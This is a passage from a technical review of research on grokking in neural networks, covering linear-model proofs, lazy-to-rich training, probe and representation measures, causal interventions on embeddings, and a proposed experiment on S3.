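Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every training example. Training finds the right value for $w_1$, but the gradient for $w_2$ is always zero, so without weight decay $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. The model fits its training set perfectly but makes errors on test examples where $x_2$ is not zero. Weight decay slowly shrinks $w_2$ towards zero.

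A model with more features than training examples always has directions like this, because $n$ examples span at most $n$ dimensions. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, used this fact to prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with squared error and weight decay. Let $\theta_\perp$ be the part of the weights at right angles to all the training examples. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, it shrinks as

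$$\theta_\perp(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_\perp(0).$$

In the directions the examples span, each step multiplies the error by at most $1 - \eta(\mu + \lambda)$, apart from a small bias due to weight decay. Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the examples are represented in the weakest of these directions.

If $\mu$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the two rates are far apart. An error that decays at rate $r$ takes $\ln(100)/r$ time units to fall from 10 to 0.1, which is 4.6 for $r = 1$ and 4,605 for $r = 0.001$. The model fits its training set on the short timescale and generalises on the long one.

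Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the training error becomes small early, while the test error stays large for much longer before it also becomes small. The delay grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so it can be made arbitrarily long by weakening the decay. In their standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and the test error takes at least 12,000. Smaller training sets lengthened the delay because the model fitted them sooner, while the number of features made little difference.

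The late fall in test error requires a condition on the target. Weight decay pulls unseen weights towards zero, which is not necessarily their correct value. If the correct $w_2$ in the small example is 3, the model ends up with an error of 3 in that weight however long it trains. The proof therefore assumes that some weights $\theta^*$ on the fixed features reproduce the target exactly, and that these weights are small relative to the number of examples:

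$$n \gtrsim \frac{b^4\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert^4}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to a constant and a factor for the desired certainty. Here $b$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the test error we want to reach. Halving $\epsilon$ requires four times as many examples, and doubling the target's weights requires sixteen times as many.

The standard experiment is very easy because its target is so small that a model that always answered zero would have a test error of about 0.001, ten times lower than the threshold for generalisation. The late improvement therefore comes mostly from removing the random starting weights, and the model needs to learn almost nothing about the target. Xu and colleagues point out that the final solution is the one that training without weight decay would reach from weights of zero. Starting from zero would remove the delay.

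### Delay without weight decay

Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai had already analysed grokking in linear regression without weight decay in 2023. According to Xu and colleagues, that analysis covers Gaussian data with about as many features as examples and is not fully rigorous. In this setting, the training data can vary very little along some directions. Suppose the variance along one direction is 0.001 in the training set and 1 in the test data. A weight error of 10 in this direction adds only 0.1 to the squared training error but 100 to the squared test error. The gradient is also a thousand times smaller than in a direction with a variance of 1, so gradient descent corrects the error on the longer of the two timescales above.

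The sudden rise in such models can come from how accuracy is defined. A regression model's answers count as right or wrong only once someone chooses a tolerance, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* credits Levi and colleagues with showing that this choice can produce a sharp jump without any new representation. Xu and colleagues likewise found that test error fell smoothly and that the familiar plateau appeared only when they counted the predictions within a tolerance of the target.

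*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) attributes the delay in Levi and colleagues' model to comparing training loss with test accuracy. Vedantam and colleagues found a linear classifier in which test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, again without weight decay. The classifier has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a bias $b$, and the best boundary between the two classes has a bias of zero. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these examples, they push the bias away from zero.

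Accuracy depends on the displacement of the boundary, $b/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$. The bias settles at a constant while the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the displacement shrinks extremely slowly. Halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. The length of the delay depends on the balance between the classes among these few examples.

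*Statistical Vignettes* adds a case in which the model has to strengthen a useful feature that starts out weak. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, one feature equal to $sy$ with a small $s$, and $d$ features of pure noise. Each noise feature has an ordinary weight, but the weight of the useful feature is a product $uv$ of two trainable numbers. When both numbers are small, the product grows slowly, and meanwhile the model quickly fits most of the training labels through chance correlations with the noise features.

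Without weight decay, the contribution of the useful feature, $c = suv$, then follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx 2s\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)c\,(1-c).$$

One experiment used 400 examples, 360 noise features and $s = 0.01$. In this setting, 95% test accuracy requires $c$ to reach about 0.83. Starting from 0.001, $c$ takes about 4,250 time units to get there, or 425 if the signal is ten times stronger. If there are more noise features than examples, the noise features can fit every label. The gradient for the useful feature then disappears, and test accuracy stays near chance.

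Weight decay prolongs the delay here, the opposite of its effect in ridge regression, because it also shrinks $u$ and $v$. In this experiment, any decay above about 0.00017 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%. Weight decay helps only when it removes harmful weights faster than it weakens useful ones.

In all these models, a measure of the features would stay constant while test accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100%, so a long delay alone is not evidence that a representation is forming. But the linear models probably do not explain grokking on small arithmetic tables, because networks that change their features can generalise there with a number of training pairs below Mohamadi and colleagues' limit for fixed features.

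### From lazy to rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* combines fixed and changing features in one account. A network can begin by fitting its training set almost as a linear model would, with its initial features, and learn better features only later. Researchers call the early behaviour lazy and the later behaviour rich. During lazy training, the weights $w$ stay so close to their starting values $w_0$ that

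$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is a linear model in the weights, with the gradients $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ as its features. Their inner products form the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

The kernel determines how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. If $K(x,x')$ is large, learning $x'$ also moves the output for $x$.

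One of the account's two main quantities is the laziness parameter $\alpha$, which multiplies the change in the network's output since the start of training. If $\alpha$ is 100, the weights need to move only a hundredth as far as they would if $\alpha$ were 1 to produce the same change in output, so the features hardly change before the network has fitted its training set. The experiments use a learning rate divided by $\alpha^2$ to keep early training at the same speed.

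Kernel-task alignment measures how well the initial kernel suits the labels $y$:

$$\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

For labels of 1 and −1, the alignment between the kernel and the labels is 1 if the kernel has one positive value for every pair of examples with the same label and the negative of that value for every other pair. If learning an example affects only that example, the alignment is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 examples. A lazy network can then memorise but cannot generalise.

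The main experiments use a task in which lazy and rich training need very different amounts of data. The target is the square of a single weighted sum of $D$ inputs. The initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, so lazy training needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. With 100 inputs, lazy training needs roughly 10,000 examples and feature learning roughly 100. Grokking should be possible between these two amounts, and a two-layer network grokked there with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It first fitted the training examples with a largely linear function, which raised its test loss. The test loss fell later, as the hidden weights turned towards the direction that determines the target.

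Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and worsened the final test loss, while a small $\alpha$ removed the delay. Poorer initial alignment also lengthened the delay, but it improved the final result because the network could not rely on its initial features and had to learn better ones. Late generalisation therefore does not necessarily mean a poor final solution.

Another experiment kept $\alpha$ fixed and varied the labels, using eigenvectors of the initial kernel ranked from easiest to hardest for a lazy network to learn. With the first eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. Delay therefore appeared when the initial features were inadequate but the data were sufficient to learn better ones.

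Changing $\alpha$ also controlled the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, where grokking disappeared at $\alpha = 0.15$. On handwritten digits, *Omnigrok* had produced a delay with large starting weights, and a small enough $\alpha$ removed it without changing those weights. In this account, large starting weights matter because they make training lazy. For a two-layer network, doubling them has about the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$.

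The evidence does not fully separate laziness from logit scale as explanations for the delay. Truong divided the logits by a temperature $T$, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to $1/T$, apart from adjustments to the learning rate. His networks generalised sooner at higher temperatures, as both explanations predict. Measuring how far the features moved in his runs would help to distinguish the two explanations. Xu and colleagues also note that nobody has proved from start to finish that a transition from lazy to rich training produces grokking.

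### Measuring the encoder and readout separately

Under a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, a network's features should hardly improve until test accuracy begins to rise. Chou and colleagues tested this by tracking the encoder and the readout separately. They propose that the encoder improves throughout training, but the readout adapts faster and fits the training examples before the features are good enough to generalise to the test examples.

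Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. They group the hidden features of all examples by correct answer, project two groups onto a random subspace, and check whether a flat boundary can still separate them. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest subspace dimension at which the groups can be separated at least half the time. A low value means the groups are easy to separate from many directions.

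The critical dimension can differ between representations whose best boundaries are equally good. For example, a vertical line separates two side-by-side clouds of points equally well whether the clouds are short or tall. But if they are tall, most random projections onto a single line mix them together, so the critical dimension is higher. Chou and colleagues prefer a measure that depends on many possible boundaries because a readout trained on few examples may not find the best one.

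They also train a linear probe, which is a new readout on the frozen features. They use the same training examples as for the network, with strong weight decay to discourage memorisation. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples estimates how accurate a well-chosen readout of the current features could be.

Their last main measure is kernel alignment, calculated from the last hidden features. It is high when examples with the same answer have similar features. They show that the unnormalised alignment is proportional to how fast the loss would initially fall if the features were frozen, the loss were squared error and the readout started from zero. They calculate alignment separately for training and held-out examples and use the difference to indicate which examples the readout's updates favour.

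Chou and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each of three tasks, addition modulo 113, composition in $S_5$ and sparse parity, with three random seeds. For addition, they used each pair of different numbers in only one order, so no held-out example appeared in the training set with its numbers swapped. They also trained control networks that generalised without a long delay. The output scale in the table multiplies the initial weights of the readout.

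| Task | Network | Training data: grokking run | Training data: control | Output scale: grokking run, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Fully connected | 50% | 60% | 1, 0.005 |
| Addition | Transformer | 60% | 60% | 2, 0.3 |
| Permutations | Fully connected | 42% | 75% | 1, 0.01 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 40% | 75% | 1, 0.1 |
| Sparse parity | Fully connected | 1,200 examples | 5,000 examples | 1, 0.1 |
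| Sparse parity | Transformer | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 1, 1 |

In every combination of task and network, the critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. When the rise began, the critical dimension had already completed between 5% and 50% of its total fall on test data, and between 20% and 80% on training data. For most tasks, Chou and colleagues defined the start of the rise as the point when test accuracy exceeded 5% of its eventual maximum.

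This is good evidence against the idea that features stay completely fixed until grokking begins, but weaker evidence against the lazy-to-rich account in general, which allows for a gradual transition. At the lower end of the range, 95% of the improvement on test data came after test accuracy had started to rise, roughly as that account predicts. The sparse-parity transformer also grokked with only one of its three seeds, so we can learn little about grokking from its average.

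Before grokking, kernel alignment was higher on training examples than on held-out ones. In the permutation example that Chou and colleagues show in detail, the difference peaked at about the time the network fitted its training set, then faded as the network generalised. The difference was much smaller in the controls, but most of them also had more training data, which alone should make training and held-out examples more alike. The addition transformer gives the cleanest comparison because its control used the same amount of data and differed only in the output scale and the learning rate that depends on it.

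The evidence that the readout favours the training examples is indirect, because the alignment is calculated from the hidden features and the labels, without the readout's weights. A difference between training and held-out examples therefore shows that the encoder groups the training examples better. This would push the readout towards fitting them, as Chou and colleagues say, but it also means that the encoder has partly memorised the training set. The division into a slowly generalising encoder and a quickly memorising readout is therefore less clean than it first appears.

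Chou and colleagues used further measures of the groups' shape to compare fully connected networks with transformers. In both, the groups became smaller and lower-dimensional. Their centres became more aligned in fully connected networks and less aligned in transformers, which suggests that the two architectures separate their classes in different ways. How this relates to the circuits inside the networks is unknown.

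### Probe accuracy and excess accuracy

One direct test for a slow readout is to fit a new one to the network's current features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this at intervals during training on addition modulo 31, fitting the new readout to the training pairs without putting it into the network. In all 20 runs, the check at step 6,500 was the first at which the new readout reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs. The networks themselves took between 9,631 and 11,665 steps to reach that accuracy. For at least 3,000 steps, the features could support much better answers than the network gave.

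They also proved that such a lag can occur with specially constructed starting weights. With these weights, a refitted readout is accurate on nearly all held-out pairs after a single step, while the network itself becomes accurate only after a delay whose length we can choose. The starting features can already represent every function of the two inputs, so the network only has to find the right readout.

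A probe outperforming the network is a different finding from the network outperforming what its representation measure predicts. If a probe gets 90% of held-out pairs right and the network gets 20%, the features contain the necessary information but the network's readout does not use it well. If the network is 95% accurate and a measure of its embeddings predicts 60%, the network uses something that the measure does not count, such as a decoder that ignores irrelevant dimensions.

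Both can be true of the same network, because the measurements apply to different layers. Its embeddings may form a circle, with a representation quality index of 0, while the decoder has already turned them into hidden features that a probe can read. If the readout still relies on memorised examples, the network will be less accurate than the probe. A slow readout lowers the network's actual accuracy, which reduces any excess over the accuracy predicted from the embeddings. It cannot explain why the $S_3$ networks did better than predicted, although it could have hidden part of the excess early in training.

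A probe can also underestimate what the features allow, since a poor result may reflect how the probe was trained. In the transformers that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained, the refitted readout reached 50% accuracy later than the network in all 30 runs, typically by 500 to 1,200 steps. Both readouts are linear and use the same features, so the network had found better readout weights than the refitting method did.

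### Is grokking on handwritten digits an artefact?

Chou and colleagues also repeated the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*. They took a fully connected network with starting weights six times their normal size and trained it on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST. Training ran for 200,000 passes through the data, and test accuracy ended at around 80%.

The features got worse before test accuracy rose. The probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, whereas in the arithmetic tasks the critical dimension fell. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests an overfitted readout. Chou and colleagues conclude that the late rise in test accuracy is an artefact of the training recipe, not the result of a real improvement in the representation.

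With a more standard recipe, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. This control used normal starting weights, but also 10,000 images and only 1,000 passes through the data. It therefore shows that the recipe matters, but not which part caused the damage. The lazy-to-rich experiments are more specific, since changing the output scale was enough to remove the delay on digits.

To show how severely the recipe limits learning, Chou and colleagues compare the network's 80% accuracy with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. They describe this as the same task but don't give a source for the 98% figure or the number of training images. Support vector machines typically reach 98% when trained on all 60,000 images, and their accuracy would almost certainly be lower with 1,000. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to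 the network's smaller training set. A fair comparison would require training both models on the same 1,000 images.

The evidence that the features deteriorated does not depend on this comparison, so the diagnosis may well be right. But calling the result spurious assumes that genuine grokking requires better features. The digit network fitted its training data early and generalised late, which is all the usual definition requires. Ridge regression does the same without improving its features, and its delay follows mathematically from the training rule.

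## How the explanations are tested against each other

To test whether grokking comes with better features, researchers have to decide when to measure them. They often choose the step at which held-out accuracy rises, but *At-Grok Is Not Converged* found embeddings three to five times as complex at that step as in the finished network.

### Measuring too early

This audit measures complexity by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the embeddings use. Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of the embedding matrix, which give its extent along a set of perpendicular directions, and let $q_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ be the share of each. Then

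$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big).$$

Ten equally strong directions give a rank of 10. If one of the ten has 90% of the total and the others share the rest equally, the rank is 1.7.

The main experiments ran fully connected networks for 200,000 steps on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with the weight norm clamped at several levels. In the networks that generalised fastest on addition, the effective rank was about 50 when held-out accuracy reached 90% and fell to about 7 by the end. The embeddings settled a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after accuracy rose, which is about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. The lag depends on how close to the final value counts as settled, but it was always at least 10,000 steps.

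An early measurement can even reverse a comparison. At the lowest norm in the addition experiment, the rank was 46 when accuracy rose and 42 at the end of training. At a norm 5% higher, it was 48 and then 12. Anyone who stopped at the rise would think the first group had slightly simpler embeddings, although its final rank is more than three times higher. (The first group never quite reached 100% accuracy, which may be why its embeddings did not compress.)

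The error was smaller in transformers, where the early value was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final one. In a transformer without normalisation, 87% of the compression was complete when accuracy rose. Adding LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, reduced this to 25%, though the comparison used few seeds. The value may still change after long training, since some networks stayed at a rank of about 22 after generalising and then fell to about 4 as their weight norm doubled.

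This kind of lag can make accuracy appear to exceed representation quality even when the embeddings explain every answer. Suppose two sums of embeddings should be equal but start at a distance of 1, and the distance shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 1,000 steps. The decoder gives both the same answer once the distance is within 0.5, which takes about 700 steps. They count as equal in the representation quality index only once the distance is within 0.01, which takes about 4,600 steps. For the 3,900 steps in between, the network correctly answers a pair that is not included in its predicted accuracy, but this excess disappears if the run continues.

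The audit does not show that this happened on $S_3$, because effective rank and RQI measure different things. Embeddings on a circle have a rank of 2 and an RQI of 0, so compression does not necessarily raise RQI. Testing for it would require training Liu and colleagues' networks until RQI itself stopped changing.

### Better embeddings from a weaker network

Timing alone cannot show whether a representation causes generalisation, so several researchers have changed the representation and measured the effect on accuracy. *Let Me Grok for You* first trains a small network, with four-dimensional embeddings and 16 hidden units, on the same training set as a larger network. It then uses the small network's embedding matrix $A$ to initialise the larger network's embeddings, which are the product $AB$. $B$ starts as a random matrix that expands the four dimensions to 128, and both matrices can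 change during training.

On addition modulo 113, with 25% of the table for training, copying the small network's embeddings into the large one nearly removed the delay. The researchers copied the embeddings at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 to find out what the small network had to learn first. The large network performed better when the small one was more accurate on held-out pairs at the time of copying, and only embeddings from a small network that had already begun to grok gave near-perfect accuracy with little delay. All eight copies had the same four-dimensional form, so a limit on dimensions cannot explain the benefit by itself.

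The small network does not need to be very accurate. An eight-layer transformer generalised with little delay after receiving embeddings from a network that had just reached 30% held-out accuracy. Training both networks took 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer alone. The transformer reached much higher accuracy with these embeddings than the small network had, although it could also improve them as it trained.

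These experiments also test the lazy-to-rich account. Models with one-hot embeddings still grokked after the researchers tuned the scale of the starting weights. The neural tangent kernel changed in a similar way with all four kinds of embedding, but only some of them produced a sharp delay. A late departure from lazy training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of grokking.

### Demanding a particular structure

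Transferred embeddings carry a lot of information at once. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, used a more selective intervention. He trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with an extra term in the loss that asks the network to group its training examples in a chosen way. Let $z_i$ be the last hidden features of example $i$, projected to 64 dimensions and scaled to length 1, and let $P(i)$ be the other examples in its group. The term is

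$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = -\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{q\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_q/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. It is small when each example is close to its own group and far from the others. Howe could therefore change the structure that the term demands without changing its form or strength.

The true grouping puts together examples with the same sum. A coherent but wrong grouping uses the difference $a-b$, which requires the same waves in $a$ and $b$ but combines them differently. A third grouping shuffles the labels, so the groups keep their sizes but the network can only memorise them. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two more. One puts pairs together if both numbers fall in the same bands of ten, and the other links only mirrored pairs, $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$.

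| What the extra term groups together | Runs that generalised within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Shuffled groups | 0 of 20 |
| Same bands of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Mirrored pairs | 15 of 15 |

This is the best causal evidence for the representation account. The true and shuffled groupings differ only in content, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million experiments. Bands of ten are as orderly as sums, but Fourier waves cannot easily express them, and they blocked generalisation almost as completely as shuffled groups did. Generalisation depended on whether the required structure could be built from the features that the generalising circuit uses.

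Weight norm does not explain the difference. The true grouping raised the norm two- to threefold, so Howe trained 15 networks without the extra term while forcing their norm to follow the same path. None generalised, and their logits grew to around 10,000. The shuffled grouping kept the logits moderate, as the true one did, but its networks never generalised either, so moderate logits are not enough without suitable features.

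Howe also tracked two probes of the representation. One measured how much of the embeddings' variation lay in their eight strongest frequencies. The other compared the similarity of held-out examples that share an answer with the similarity of those that do not. In the first study, 51 of the 95 runs generalised, and none did so before at least one of these probes had moved past a set threshold. This was true even though the interventions had spread the generalisation times from 2,000 steps to tens of thousands. The other 44 runs do not test this order because they never generalised.

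The thresholds make this order less surprising. The similarity gap had to pass only 0.05, while generalisation required 95% accuracy, so two quantities that rose together would also have crossed their thresholds in this order. The second probe also measures something close to accuracy, because a network whose last hidden features already group held-out pairs by answer needs only a suitable readout to answer them correctly. The result fits the representation account well, but a fading memorising circuit could produce the same order.

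Demanding the wrong structure hurt more than supplying the right one helped. Only 22 of the 30 runs that received the true grouping generalised, whereas all ten ordinary runs did. The grouping shortened training only at the highest of its three strengths, by a median factor of 1.25, and slowed it slightly at the other two. Howe attributed the failures to the rising norm. When he kept the true grouping and clamped the norm at 45, all ten runs generalised, a median of 8.6 times faster than ordinary training.

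The follow-up showed that most of this speed came from the clamp. At the best norm, ordinary training was as fast as training with the true grouping. Raising the norm by 10 slowed ordinary training about 31-fold, but slowed training with the grouping only 1.22-fold. These figures are rough because each norm was tested with only three seeds, but they suggest that the effect of the norm depends on the representation, and vice versa.

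Two further results indicate that a network needs to be given little structure. Applying the true grouping for only the first 2,000 steps led all ten runs to generalise, 2.7 times faster than without it. When the grouping was applied throughout, eight of the ten runs generalised, and the speed-up was 1.25 times. Linking mirrored pairs gave the same median speed-up, although only 31% of the training pairs had their mirror image in the training set. Symmetry alone would let a network answer only about 30% of the held-out pairs, so the networks must have learned the rest of the rule themselves.

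### Limiting the number of dimensions

The next intervention contains no information about the task. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised variation in the hidden features outside their strongest directions. If $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$ are the variances of a layer's features along its principal components, the penalty for that layer is

$$\sum_{j=d^*+1}^{d}\mu_j,$$

where $d^*$ is the number of directions that the network can use freely. The penalty starts after 1,000 or 2,000 steps in most runs, when the network has had time to fit its training set. The table gives the average number of steps to generalise with the best settings found for each task.

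| Network | Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Addition modulo 97 | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| Fully connected | Division modulo 97 | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| Fully connected | Permutations, $S_5$ | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer | Addition modulo 97 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer | Division modulo 97 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer | Permutations, $S_5$ | 72,600 | 48,900 |

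The speed-up on addition is more than fiftyfold, but the comparison uses a slow baseline. Just raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the fully connected network's average to 27,200 steps. The gain on permutations also depended heavily on the settings, and in two further sweeps every average was close to or above 150,000 steps.

A drop in dimension alone did not make the networks generalise. Without the penalty, the dimension of the last hidden layer fell to half its initial value after about 19,000 steps, but the networks generalised about 264,000 steps later. With the penalty, that gap was only 2,000 to 3,000 steps. Too strict a limit can also prevent generalisation. Transformers with 128-dimensional features generalised in all five ordinary runs, but in only one of five when the penalty left them four free directions.

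Kazanskii found compression before generalisation, while the audit found it afterwards. Both can be right, because the order depends on the layer measured and the threshold used. Kazanskii measured hidden features and set the threshold at a fall of one half, whereas the audit measured embeddings and set it at the point where they had almost stopped changing.

The penalty may also work partly by shrinking the features overall. It depends on absolute variance, so a network can reduce the penalty by making all its features smaller, which would lower the logits unless the readout grew to compensate. A penalty that shrank every direction equally would help separate the two effects.

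Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, found a counterexample to the idea that embeddings must become simpler. Their transformers rescaled every hidden vector to length 1 and started with some embedding coordinates set to Fourier waves. After 50,000 steps on addition modulo 113, these networks were 100% accurate, and their embeddings had an effective dimension of about 80, slightly more than at the start. Ordinary networks averaged 37.5% accuracy with an effective dimension of 23. The five strongest frequencies accounted for 49% of the variation in the ordinary networks' embeddings, compared with 16% in the accurate networks.

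By both measures, the more accurate networks had less structured embeddings. The two groups also differed in several other ways, so the comparison cannot show why their accuracy differed. But it does show that a network can generalise perfectly without compressing its embeddings. The useful structure was presumably in later layers, as in the transformers that grokked with frozen random embeddings.

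In a separate experiment, Hampton and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four settings: rescaled hidden vectors, readout weights of fixed length, a higher logit scale and weight decay. They used ten networks for each combination, none of which started with Fourier waves. No network generalised with rescaling alone, while some combinations without rescaling generalised every time. In networks with weight decay, however, rescaling made generalisation 8 to 37 times faster. Rescaling also fixes the length of the vector that enters the readout, so the speed-up might come from the size of the logits as well as from geometry.

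### Exchanging norm and direction

An intervention within one run can show that the run depends on some property, but not whether that property would have the same effect in another network. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, addressed this by combining parts of two networks, A and B, which were trained from different random seeds and stopped before they grokked. Truong wrote each network's weights as $\theta = ru$, where $r$ is the weight norm and $u$ is the unit vector giving their direction, then formed the combinations $r_Bu_A$ and $r_Au_B$ and continued training.

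Truong did this for ten pairs of transformers on addition modulo 59 and ten on multiplication. In all 40 combinations, the final embeddings used frequencies more like those of the network that supplied the direction. As a control, he replaced the supplied direction with a random one at the same angle from the original. The final frequencies then resembled neither network more than the other, so the result depended on the specific direction as well as the size of the change.

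The norm had a weaker effect, moving the time of generalisation on average about 30% of the way towards that of the network the norm came from. This seems small compared with the effect of clamping, but the norm was free to drift back here, as it was after a single rescaling.

Truong also turned the direction gradually from one network's to the other's. The final circuit stayed close to the original, then switched over a narrow range. Networks with a high norm switched after 24% to 44% of the turn, and those with a low norm after 64% to 89%. The high-norm networks were also further from grokking, so this difference may reflect how far training had progressed.

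I think the direction's success in 40 out of 40 tests is less informative than it sounds, because the direction fixes every weight up to one overall scale, including those in the embeddings, decoder and readout. The experiment establishes that a partly trained network is already biased towards a particular circuit, but not which layers carry that bias. When Truong exchanged smaller groups of weights, those from the attention, hidden and readout layers each shifted the result towards their source network, but he tested only three pairs per task.

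### Necessary, sufficient and transferable causes

A cause is necessary if networks cannot generalise without it. It is sufficient in a given setting if adding it makes them generalise, and transferable if it keeps its effect in a separately trained network. Confusing these three properties makes the explanations seem to conflict more than they do.

Embeddings from a small network help a larger one with a different architecture. But learned embeddings are not necessary, because some networks generalise with frozen random ones. Good starting embeddings are not always sufficient either. When Hampton and colleagues started ordinary transformers with Fourier waves in some embedding coordinates, eight of ten runs generalised with weight decay and none did without it. The other coordinates were random, so the networks could still use them to memorise. A network can also lose a general solution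 it already has, as in ungrokking.

In Howe's shuffled groups, a conflicting representation was enough to prevent generalisation within 50,000 steps. This supports the view that suitable hidden features are necessary, but it doesn't show how a network obtains them or whether they first appear in the embeddings or in the decoder.

### A proposed test of the excess on $S_3$

None of these interventions used the matrix model in which Liu and colleagues found excess accuracy. A test of where that excess comes from could start by training networks on half of the 36 products until RQI, predicted accuracy and true accuracy have all stayed constant for a long time. If the excess shrinks to zero by then, embeddings that settled late were the cause.

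1. **Subtract guessing.** Take the guessing baseline, $(1-\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}})/6$, away from each seed's excess and average the results.

2. **Recompute predicted accuracy layer by layer.** Let $h_\ell(a,b)$ be the output of decoder layer $\ell$, with $h_0$ the matrix product itself. At each layer, count the training pairs and every held-out pair $(a,b)$ for which

$$\|h_\ell(a,b)-h_\ell(c,d)\|\le\delta_\ell$$

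for some training pair $(c,d)$ with the same answer. The tolerance $\delta_\ell$ could be 1% of the typical distance between pairs with different answers at that layer, so that a change of scale has no effect. It is too loose if many held-out pairs also match training pairs with the wrong answer. Repeating the count at layer 0 with a somewhat larger tolerance would reveal near misses.

3. **Freeze the embeddings and retrain the decoder.** Train perhaps 20 new decoders from different seeds on the same matrices and training pairs, and record which held-out pairs each gets right. Two decoders that guess independently would both be right on only half a pair out of 18, on average. Decoders trained on frozen random matrices would provide a control.

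4. **Ablate the proposed circuit.** On $S_3$, it would not help to remove every hidden feature that varies with the answer, because this would destroy a memorised solution too. Instead, divide the matrix product into the part that the circuit is supposed to read and the rest, then replace one part with that of another pair. If the decoder reads only a 2 × 2 block, replacing that block should produce the other pair's answer, and replacing the rest should change nothing. If the circuit passes this test, a proved accuracy bound could establish how many answers it guarantees.

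5. **Change the training fraction and the group.** Repeat the test with 12, 24 and 30 training products, then on $S_4$, which has 24 permutations, and on $S_5$. With half of the table for training and no parallelograms, guessing adds only 0.021 to accuracy on $S_4$ and 0.004 on $S_5$. Matrices of size 3 × 3 can represent $S_4$ exactly, but $S_5$ needs at least 4 × 4.

| Explanation | Excess after subtracting guesses | Where predicted accuracy rises | Results of new decoders | Effect of replacing the part read | Larger groups |
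|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | About zero | Only at the output | Different pairs right each time | No consistent answer | Excess disappears |
| Tolerance too strict | Positive | At layer 0, with a looser tolerance | Same pairs right | No separate part to replace | Excess remains |
| Decoder ignores some dimensions | Positive | At the first layer | Same pairs right if they ignore the same dimensions | Answer follows the replacement | Excess remains |
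| Circuit deeper in the decoder | Positive | At a later layer | Same pairs right if training finds the circuit again | Answer follows the replacement | Excess remains with enough data |
| Circuit for the sign only | Small, about 0.08 | Only at the output | Different pairs right, but errors keep the correct sign | Only the sign follows | Excess shrinks |

More than one explanation could easily contribute to the excess. In that case, the rise in predicted accuracy at each layer is that layer's share of the excess, and the allowance for guessing should cover only the pairs that remain unexplained. This allowance is smaller than the one in the first step, which treats every pair outside the original prediction as a guess.

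Varying the training fraction provides a separate test of the competition theory. Below the critical dataset size, memorisation should dominate and most of the excess should disappear, even with embeddings that could support more correct answers. Near that size, removing the decoder's memorising neurons should raise held-out accuracy. If unsuitable features were limiting accuracy instead, removing those neurons would make little difference.

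The retrained decoders can also help explain the delay, if the original networks had one. If slowly learned embeddings caused it, a new decoder on the finished matrices should generalise almost as soon as it fits its training set. If competition inside the decoder caused it, the delay should return, and stronger weight decay should shorten it. If logit scale caused it, a higher temperature should shorten the delay without changing which held-out pairs the decoder eventually gets right.
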